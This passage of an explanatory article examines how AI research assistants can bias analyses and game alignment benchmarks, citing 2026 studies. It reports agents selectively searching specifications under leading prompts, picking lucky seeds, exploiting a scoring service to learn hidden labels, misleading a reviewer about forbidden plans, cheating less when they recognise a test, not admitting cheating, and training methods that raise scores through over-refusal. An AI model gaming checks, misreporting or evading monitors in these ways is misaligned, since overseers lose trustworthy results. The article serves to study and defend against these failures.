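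The agents also receive a list of the things they can change. In AI safety research, somebody has to come up with that list, and it may leave out the cause. Interventions are also less exact. For example, adding a safety reminder to a prompt also makes the prompt longer and may change its tone. Researchers can't directly set some factors, such as how suspicious a model is that it is being tested.

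In other ways, the benchmarks are harder than real research. ACED is designed so that knowledge of the field doesn't help, whereas an engineer who knows how a coding agent was built can rule out many causes without an experiment. Few of the tests allow thousands of reruns, which are practical with a small language model because each takes little compute.

### A plan to check before the experiment runs

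A person can catch many of these mistakes by reading the experiment plan. In an invented example, a company finds that a reminder reduces cheating by its coding agent from 22% of tasks to 16%. The company plans to have software run every test automatically and wants to know whether the reminder will still be useful once it does. An AI research assistant could submit the following plan.

1. **Question.** Does the reminder reduce cheating directly, or only by making the agent run more tests?
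2. **Groups.** The agent does every task under five conditions. In three of them it decides which tests to run, and its instructions contain the reminder, neutral text of the same length, or no added text. In the other two, software runs every test and the agent can run none itself, and the instructions contain either the reminder or the neutral text.
3. **What stays fixed.** All groups use the same 700 tasks, the same version of the agent, and the same tools and time limit. Every run starts from a fresh copy.
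4. **Size.** A difference of 6 points needs about 680 runs per group. Using 700 gives 3,500 runs in total.
5. **Outcome.** Staff who cannot see the group decide whether the agent cheated, using one written definition.
6. **Pilot.** The assistant first runs 50 separate tasks with neutral text and automatic tests. If cheating has almost vanished, the reminder has nothing left to reduce, and the main experiment needs harder tasks.
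7. **Records and access.** The assistant sees the full log of earlier runs at every step but cannot open the scoring files. In CausalGame, some agents read the name of the hidden scenario from a leaked label, which raised survival in those trials by an average of 18.5 points.
8. **Stopping.** The assistant reports only after all 3,500 runs have finished, and it lists every run that crashed.

The plan also has to state what each explanation predicts.

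| Explanation | Reminder compared with neutral text, agent chooses its tests | Reminder compared with neutral text, software runs every test | Neutral text compared with no added text, agent chooses its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reminder works directly | Less cheating | Less cheating | No difference |
| The reminder works only through extra testing | Less cheating | No difference | No difference |
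| Any added text has the same effect | No difference | No difference | Less cheating |

If the reminder works in both of the first two ways, the reduction should be smaller when software runs every test. The experiment also needs a definition of "no difference". With 700 runs per group, the 95% interval extends about 4 points either side of the estimate, so a result near zero would rule out a 6-point effect but not a 3-point one. If a 3-point effect would matter to the company, the experiment is too small.

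The reviewer should compare the rows of the table before approving any runs. If two rows are identical, no result could distinguish between those explanations, and the assistant would have to change the groups. For instance, without the neutral text, the plan could not distinguish a reminder that works directly from one that works only by making the prompt longer.

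## Keeping the analysis and the verdict independent of the wanted answer

A well-designed experiment can still lead to a false conclusion, because there is usually more than one defensible way to analyse the results. The analyst has to decide which runs to exclude, how to score the outcome, what to adjust for and which subgroups to examine. This freedom allows specification search, in which the analyst reports only the analyses that give the wanted result. When the wanted result is statistical significance, researchers also call this practice p-hacking.

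Chance alone is often enough for such a search to succeed. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. With 20 independent tests and no effect in any of them, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%.

Twenty analyses of the same data are not independent, because they share most of their numbers. The probability that at least one gives a false positive is therefore lower than it would be for twenty independent analyses, but it usually stays well above 5%. Confounding may also bias some versions of the analysis more than others, so a search can pick out a biased result, which is worse than a chance finding.

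Researchers have always been able to try different analyses until one gives the answer they want, but each new analysis used to take time. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents have removed this limit. They contrast data analysis with programming, where an agent can test its program and each failure rules out a wrong version. Reanalysing a fixed data set rules out much less and mostly adds to the results an analyst can choose from.

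In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a data set on the behaviour of 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. Within minutes, the agent had tested all pairwise correlations and reported the strongest, a link between more education and fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). Ten variables, for example, make 45 pairs. If no pair were related and the tests were independent, the smallest p-value would be 0.019 or lower about 58% of the time. Claude Code disclosed its search, so a reader could discount a result that would otherwise have looked like fairly good evidence.

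### How much agents differ when nobody wants a particular answer

Agents can reach different results even when the prompt favours none of them. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6, the same instructions and the same ten years of trading data from a fund that tracks the US stock market. Each agent worked alone and estimated the yearly change in six features of the market. A "nonstandard error" is the uncertainty that comes from analysts making different choices, while a standard error comes from sampling.

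The spread in the table is the interquartile range, the width of the range that holds the middle half of the estimates.

| What the agents measured | Median change per year | Spread, in percentage points | Main choice behind the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.1% | 2.4 | Which of two statistics to use |
| Quoted spread (a trading cost) | −6.2% | 0.4 | Whether to take logarithms |
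| Realised spread (traders' gross profit) | +4.8% | 5.3 | How to weight the trades |
| Trading volume | +5.8% | 10.7 | Whether to count dollars or shares |
| Volatility within the day | +3.1% | 0.5 | Whether to take logarithms |
| Price impact of trades | −10.3% | 10.3 | Which of three measures to use |

The instructions defined the quoted spread exactly, so all 150 agents agreed that it had fallen. But the instructions did not define trading volume. Ninety agents counted dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6%. Both answers are correct, since the fund's price roughly doubled over the period. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation in the volume estimates, and agents that made the same choice agreed almost perfectly.

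The choices also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one statistic and all the Opus agents used the other. Running one model many times therefore understates how much reasonable analysts could disagree.

The same ambiguity is common in AI safety. Suppose a company trains a model to be more honest and compares 1,000 conversations from before the training with 1,000 from after. The old model made 10 statements per conversation, and 2% of them were deliberately false, for a total of 200 deliberately false statements. The new model made 20 statements per conversation, and 1.5% were deliberately false, for a total of 300. Deception fell per statement but rose per conversation, so an assistant told only to "find out whether deception fell" could honestly report either result.

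This spread lets a user choose among results. Two fifths of the agents reported that trading volume fell. A user who wanted that answer and ran three agents would have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of getting it at least once, even if no agent did anything wrong.

### What happens when the prompt favours an answer

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. They varied how the prompt described the research and how hard it pushed for a significant result. Balani and Panda summarise the findings in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026). The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented the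 search for such results as a way to report uncertainty, both agents systematically searched through different versions of the analysis. They inflated the result more when a study's design left more choices open.

The refusals therefore seem to have depended on how the request was worded. Exploring the range of plausible estimates is good practice if the analyst reports the whole range, so an agent should not refuse every such request. It is misconduct to present one end of the range as the finding.

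Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, examined where a biased prompt affects an analysis. They used data that 73 human teams had already analysed to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) each completed 20 independent runs, from planning to written conclusion, under each of three prompts. One was neutral, and another told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces this support. The third, the confirmatory prompt, told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

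The stated belief had little effect. Both agents' average estimates barely changed, and the number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose only from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. The confirmatory prompt gave a very different result.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
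| Runs concluding that the data support the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans containing an explicit verdict rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code's verdicts went from 10% to 90% support while its estimates barely changed. A reviewer who looked only at the estimates would have concluded that the prompt had almost no effect.

A verdict rule turns estimates into a conclusion. For example, under one of Claude Code's neutral plans, the conclusion would have been "support" if at least four of six estimates were negative and statistically significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, Claude Code mostly dropped such rules instead of loosening them. The share of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 of 20 to 2 of 20. Twelve plans had no explicit rule, and at least ten of those runs ended in support. Claude Code openly relaxed its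 standard in only three runs. In one of them, it decided after seeing the results that 16 of 18 estimates pointing in the right direction was enough, whether or not they were significant.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the prompt had its effect through the missing rules, but judging by their own counts, this seems to be only part of the explanation. Among runs with a rule in the plan, none of the 11 under the neutral prompt supported the hypothesis, compared with at least six of the eight under the confirmatory prompt. A rule gives little protection if the agent that writes and applies it already knows which answer the user wants.

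Codex had no rules to abandon, but under the confirmatory prompt the number of its runs with an either-or rule rose from one to five. Such a rule declares support if either of two measures of immigration has a significant negative effect, which gives the hypothesis two chances to succeed without lowering the threshold for either. The share of Codex's estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis also fell, from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues do not think the prompt steered Codex's analysis, and the confidence intervals overlap, but mild steering would also reduce unfavourable results.

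The confirmatory prompt called for selection, so Claude Code was following its instructions. That matters less to someone who reads only the conclusion and not the prompt.

Another experiment suggests that prompts can change the estimates too. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models simulated data on hospital prices, in which mergers raised prices by a known amount. Neutral prompts began "I want to determine whether" hospitals raise prices after a merger, and others began "I want to show that" they do or do not. When asked to show no increase, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 reported much smaller effects than under the neutral prompt. The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt were often the ones whose estimates changed most.

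The two experiments may disagree less than they appear to. When a model concluded that there was no effect, Allen and Peterson recorded its estimate as zero, so some of the movement may come from changed verdicts. They also recorded only the headline estimate from each response, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues counted every estimate in a run. If an agent produced the same set of estimates but put a different one in the headline, only Allen and Peterson's measure would change.

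The models could choose among several correct numbers from the hospital data. Prices in the affected departments eventually rose by about 8.3%. The eventual rise averaged about 4.2% across all departments, and the average rise across all departments over the whole period after the mergers was about 2%. These are different estimands, so a user who specifies the estimand in advance removes the choice between them.

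All of these tests came before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the rates may be different for the newest models.

### Two agents and the effect of vitamin D

Fa and Culjak gave two GPT-5.2-Codex agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. Agent A had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and Agent B had to find no association. Both succeeded. The outcome was a questionnaire score from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning more symptoms. Agent A reported its estimate per 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (nmol/L) and Agent B per 1 nmol/L, so the table divides Agent A's numbers by ten.

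| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis the prompt called for | Survey weights, with adjustment for many factors including income, education and body mass index | No survey weights, a restricted sample, and adjustment for little more than age and sex |
| Change in score per nmol/L | −0.0045 | +0.0005 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.0068 to −0.0023 | −0.0050 to +0.0060 |
| p-value | 0.0006 | 0.855 |
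| Verdict | More vitamin D goes with fewer symptoms | No evidence of an association |

The verdicts conflict more than the estimates do. Agent A's estimate of −0.0045 lies inside Agent B's interval, so Agent B's data are compatible with the association that Agent A found. Agent B's interval is more than twice as wide as Agent A's, and Agent B's analysis could not distinguish a small negative association from none. "No evidence of an association" is therefore accurate, but it doesn't show that the association is absent.

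Both agents also found that any association is tiny. Agent A estimated that a person with 50 nmol/L more vitamin D would score about 0.2 points lower on the 27-point scale. Suppose a researcher had decided in advance that an association smaller than 0.01 points per nmol/L, or 0.5 points per 50 nmol/L, was too small to matter. Both intervals lie entirely between −0.01 and +0.01, so both agents would have reached the same verdict under that rule.

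The example provides little evidence about whether agents search for a wanted result on their own. The prompts, which GPT-5.2 had written, prescribed a different analysis to each agent and told it to try one more version if the first did not give the desired answer. But the example does show that a small change in the analysis can produce a different answer. Taking a midpoint between the two agents' conclusions would be a mistake, because Agent A's analysis accounted for the survey's design and adjusted for more of the likely confounders. Even so, neither result shows that vitamin D prevents depression, since depressed people may spend less time in the sun.

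### Defences, in the order a project needs them

The easiest defence is a neutral prompt. "Determine whether the reminder changes cheating" is better than "show that the reminder reduces cheating". To measure how much the wording matters, Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of four kinds of result, paired each with four different instructions, and ran each combination 30 times. The table shows how often the model drew the wrong conclusion, as judged by another language model that had the correct interpretation.

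| What the summary contained | Neutral | Asked for honesty | Told to look for significance | Told to be brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect due to a confounder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, in a small sample | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The neutral prompt did at least as well as an explicit request for honesty. In the 100% cell, the model mostly declared a clean null result when the sample was too small to tell whether there was an effect, rather than inventing a positive one. The perfect scores in the confounded row are less impressive than they look, because the data summary already marked that result as failing a robustness check.

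A neutral prompt should also leave out the expected result. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce published results from the original data and code. Ten of the tasks lacked something essential, so the right answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) always recognised this without the published paper, but when it was attached they did so only 63% and 90% of the time, respectively, and tended to copy the published number instead. Because having the paper slightly improved both agents' accuracy over all 221 tasks, a sensible compromise is to give the agent the description of the methods without the results.

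Somebody should next write a plan that includes a verdict rule, and fix it before the agent sees any outcomes. The plan should name the exact measure, since the choice of measure caused most of the disagreement over trading volume. In the invented experiment on the safety reminder, the 95% interval extends about 4 points either side of the estimate. If the smallest reduction worth having is 3 points, the rule could be as follows.

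| 95% interval for the change in cheating | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely below zero | The reminder reduces cheating |
| Entirely above −3 points | Any reduction is too small to matter |
| Anything else | Undecided |

An estimate of −6 points gives an interval from −10 to −2, so the reminder works. An estimate of −2 gives an interval from −6 to +2, so the result is undecided and the assistant cannot describe it as a promising reduction. Claude Code reached the wanted verdict in most runs even when it had a rule, so a person or a simple program should apply the rule to the estimates, and the assistant can then explain the verdict.

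The project also needs a log of every analysis. The software that runs the agent's code should keep it automatically, because an agent's own account may leave out its false starts. The log has to include abandoned sessions and repeated runs, such as training a model with several random seeds and choosing the best one. A reader who knows how many tests were run can then correct for that number. If there were 20 tests, requiring a p-value below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less.

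The report should show the results of all reasonable specifications, not just the preferred one. Agents make this practical. In the immigration study, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run under the neutral prompt, about three times as many as Codex. Across all its runs, 77% of the intervals included zero, so a verdict of "supported" would look doubtful if the report included that figure.

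However, the results should not be counted like votes, because the analysis the agent repeats most would get the most weight. About 35% of Claude Code's specifications exactly matched at least one of its others, and up to 18 were identical. Results for different estimands should not be counted together either. For example, 60% of agents measured trading volume in dollars, but that does not make it 60% likely that volume rose.

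Finally, somebody should separately try to refute the claim. Fa and Culjak propose a falsification-first standard, under which a result is incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can just as easily look for confounding, selection, measurement error and arbitrary choices. They suggest that authors submit analyses that others can run, and that reviewers use agents to attack the main claim. They would treat an agent's finding as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

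Telling an agent to be as critical as possible is a poor way to keep its verdict independent of the wanted answer. In Balani and Panda's test, the brutally critical prompt led the model to doubt a real effect 97% of the time and to reject the confounded effect every time. A critic that rejects nearly everything gives almost no information about which claims are false. Ordinary AI peer review also did little to settle disagreements. When Gao and Xiao's agents received written reviews from other agents, 44% of them changed an estimate noticeably, but the overall spread of estimates stayed about the same. When they saw five highly rated reports instead, many copied the methods. Of the 90 agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Agents built on the same model may also share errors.

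A better refuter runs specific tests that the claim could fail. POPPER, a system that Huang, Jin and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. Fa and Culjak describe how its agents design a sequence of tests for a hypothesis and combine the results using e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect, whatever happened in the earlier tests. One standard way to convert a p-value is

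e = 1 / (2√p).

A p-value of 0.01 then gives an e-value of 5, a p-value of 0.04 gives 2.5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The analyst multiplies the e-values as the tests come in and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 20. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many tests the agent runs and whenever it stops. P-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04 give a product of about 31, which passes the threshold. A single p-value of 0.04 after 19 failures would not reach 20, because each failure with a large p-value lowers the product. The guarantee holds only if the analyst includes every test, which is another reason to keep a complete log.

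POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with PhD-level training, in a fraction of the time. But its tests analyze existing databases, and the guarantee covers false positives due to chance, not those due to confounding, which can produce small p-values in test after test. Fa and Culjak cite one of POPPER's false positives, in which an agent found a statistical link involving a gene in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and wrongly took it as evidence of how the body regulates that gene.

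The log in which engineers switched the safety reminder on for hard tasks would mislead POPPER in the same way if the tests ignored task difficulty. The product would pass 20 almost at once, supporting the false claim that the reminder causes cheating.

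## Testing whether an alignment method works

AI research assistants also invent and test training methods. The result is usually a higher score on a safety benchmark. A reader may conclude that the method raised the score, that it made the model better aligned, or that it worked for the reason the assistant gives. These are separate causal claims, and a higher score alone establishes none of them.

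In an invented example, an assistant trains a model on 1,000 of the model's own honest answers. The model's score on a deception benchmark, where higher is better, rises from 60 to 64.

| Claim | How it could be false although the score rose | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The method raised the score | The 64 came from one lucky training run | Several runs with and without the method, after equal tuning |
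| The method improved alignment | The model learned to do well on this benchmark but still deceives people elsewhere | Tests that resemble the benchmark as little as possible |
| The honesty of the examples is the reason | 1,000 ordinary answers in the same format would have raised the score as much | A comparison in which only the honesty of the examples differs |

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which agents invented and tested training methods with little human help.

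### Nine agents and a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports on nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small, weak model takes the human's place and labels training data for a stronger one. Some of the labels are wrong, and the aim is to train the stronger model to do as well as if it had learned from correct ones.

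In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times larger. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A method that gets the student to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between them, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75.

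Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days. They shared findings and code, and their 800 agent-hours of work cost about $18,000.

The agents could not see the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 result is therefore the best of many attempts, measured on the same data used to select it.

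Testing methods on tasks the agents did not use to develop them gives better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to judging math answers and code, adjusting only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method reached 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, the latter still twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on math but made results on code worse. It relied on guesses the student made before training, which were much poorer on code.

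The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, so it is unclear whether the method helps there. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. If they are right, the method that scored 0.97 has not been tested on the production system. The method that was tested corrects the teacher's labels using the student model's own judgments of each pair of replies, and on the production data those judgments were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting the judgments would help, but they have not tested this.

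Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. On the math and coding tasks, they found patterns in the data that revealed many of the answers, so they did not need the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge. Others tried many random seeds and kept the best result, or misused the scoring service to learn hidden labels. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

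The usual held-out test did not expose the patterns. Wen and colleagues had set aside separate math and coding problems, including harder ones, but methods that exploited the patterns did well on those too. A harder problem of the same type can share the quirk that reveals the answer. The researchers therefore had the agents develop their methods on the chat data, where such tricks worked less well, and used math and coding to test transfer.

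### The best of twenty seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. Changing only the seed changes the final score. Suppose that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, following the usual bell curve, and that a new method has no effect at all. If an assistant runs the method with several seeds and reports the best, the expected result is

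average score + c × 2 points,

where c is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Seeds tried | c | Expected gain from a useless method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points |
| 150 | 2.65 | 5.3 points |

With 20 seeds, the useless method's best run is expected to score about 3.7 points above average. If the assistant ran the existing method only once, the useless method will appear to beat it about 95% of the time, because all 21 runs come from the same distribution and the existing method's single run has only a 1 in 21 chance of being the highest.

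The same thing happens when an assistant tries 150 useless methods once each and reports the one that scored best. Its log would contain 150 different methods and no repeated runs, so a reviewer who checked only for seed picking would miss the problem.

The remedy is to rerun the winning method with seeds that were not used to choose it. If the gain was luck, it should disappear on average. The rule n = 16σ² / δ² gives the number of runs each group needs, where σ is the standard deviation across runs and δ is the true difference to detect. With σ = 2, detecting a difference of 4 points takes 4 runs per group, 2 points takes 16, and 1 point takes 64. Four runs is slightly too few, because the standard deviation is uncertain with so small a sample.

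A company that needs one good model can train 20 with different seeds and keep the best, as long as it measures that model again on new data. But it can't credit the alignment method with that model's advantage over the others.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger study using Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, training a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes per attempt. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, partly because errors can go undetected in research that is harder to judge, as researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have argued.

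The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They combined these percentages with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 32%, whereas the ordinary average is 55%. A method gets zero if there is any benchmark it fails to improve.

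The table shows the results Chen and colleagues report for the best method in each main run. It also shows how a further benchmark, which the agents never saw, differed from the ones they worked on.

| Failure | Share of gap closed | What the withheld benchmark tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices between points and ethics in text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
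| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks (helping with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | An unfamiliar kind of disguise |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different privacy law, from a benchmark the agents had worked on |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from a benchmark the agents had worked on |
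| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | False premises, with repeated pushback |

Across several runs, the best methods for deception closed an average of 85% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues had closed some of the loopholes from April. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, and they had to describe each method before seeing its result. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden data before any training began.

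On all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the model without extra training on the withheld benchmark. If each result had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would have risen about once in a thousand times. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the methods taught the models something beyond the benchmarks the agents worked on. It is weaker evidence that the methods' particular ingredients mattered, because the comparison model had received no extra training rather than a different kind.

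The evidence that the methods left other abilities intact is weak too. Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, but its check rejected a method only if the method's 95% confidence interval on a capability test lay entirely below the untrained model's. A method could lose about 11 points on the 200-prompt instruction-following test and still pass. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The ten runs used only five different models, so the falls are not fully independent, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten.

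The comparison with people is the least reliable part of the study. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a training method. For deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for the agents. But the 85% averages only the winners, each the best of about 150 attempts, while the 20% averages every proposal from six people. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead.

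The human researchers also never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. This was a severe handicap because a proposal had to improve every benchmark to score above zero, and the results would have shown them which benchmark to fix. On three of the seven failures they worked on, no human proposal that passed the capability check scored above zero. Chen and colleagues do not treat the human and agent scores as directly comparable. A fairer test would compare the human proposals with each agent's first attempt, or give people the same feedback and number of attempts as the agents.

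In another of their experiments, 30 agents started from a human proposal and 30 chose their own direction. The two groups had equal resources and did about equally well.

After each run, a monitor checked for cheating, and it confirmed attempts in 39 of the 1,601 transcripts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it had imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Only one attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method. The monitor may have missed some attempts, but Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning.

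### When the measure improves and the patient dies

A benchmark score is a surrogate outcome, which is measured in place of the outcome that matters. Medical researchers have learned to distrust surrogate outcomes, largely because of a trial of heart drugs.

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress extra beats, expecting them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this. Its investigators first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients it worked for to the drug or a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

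The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, as doctors intended, but more than doubled the death rate. Extra beats were associated with death, but the drugs also affected survival by another route, probably by provoking more dangerous rhythms. In a causal graph, one arrow runs from the drug to the extra beats and another runs from the drug to death, and the effect shown by the second arrow can't be determined by measuring the extra beats.

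Training can also raise a benchmark score while making the model worse, most simply by making it refuse more requests. Chen and colleagues ran teams of agents that each tried to raise the score on a single jailbreak benchmark, and rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6%, so choosing by score alone would have favored the methods that made the model least useful. In the worst case, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

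Even the accepted winners improved little beyond the benchmark their team had worked on. On three other tests, the average change was close to zero for every team. In a similar experiment on prompt injection, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap on its own benchmark but only 2.0% on one unseen benchmark. On another unseen benchmark, the figure was −11.9%, meaning it did worse than no training.

Medical researchers judge a surrogate by checking across many treatments whether those that improve the surrogate more also improve the real outcome more. Chen and colleagues did a small version of this with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays a user who tries to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. For each of two failures, they ranked the successful methods by benchmark score, then audited four of them.

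| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Deception, Petri score | Prompt injection, Petri score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| The winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking did much better in the audit than those at the bottom, but those at the top did almost no better than those in the middle. An agent may still spend most of its effort getting from the middle to the top. The lowest-ranked deception method slightly raised the benchmark score while making the audited behaviour worse. With only four methods per failure, Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the audit gains level off or just grow too slowly to detect.

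Petri is a surrogate too, and it loses much of its value as a check once agents train against it. In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 agents created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, they closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents were trying to improve results on the same Petri audit that measured the gap, so this result lacks the independent check that the ten main runs had.

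### How often current models cheat

An agent that cheats can get a score that has nothing to do with how well the method works. The broadest current comparison of cheating is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security startup Gray Swan, which tests 20 models for reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with those in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

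| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even a low rate of cheating matters in a long search. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of attempts, independently, the chance of at least one cheat in 150 attempts is 1 − 0.992¹⁵⁰, or about 70%. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is over 99%. Rates in alignment research may differ from those in Gray Swan's scenarios, but choosing the highest-scoring attempt favours any cheat that raises the score.

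A measured cheating rate is a surrogate for how a model behaves when it does not think it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from one environment, but they suggest that a newer model may score low partly because it recognises the test.

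Asking the assistant whether it cheated is not enough. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating, and that most would not admit it.

### A test protocol

Suppose the company in the invented example wants to know whether training on honest answers works. The assistant's full method uses 1,000 honest answers, half of them to questions that pressure the model to lie. After the assistant finishes developing the method, someone else freezes the code and trains the model afresh in four ways.

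| Group | Training | What comparing it with the full method tests |
|---|---|---|
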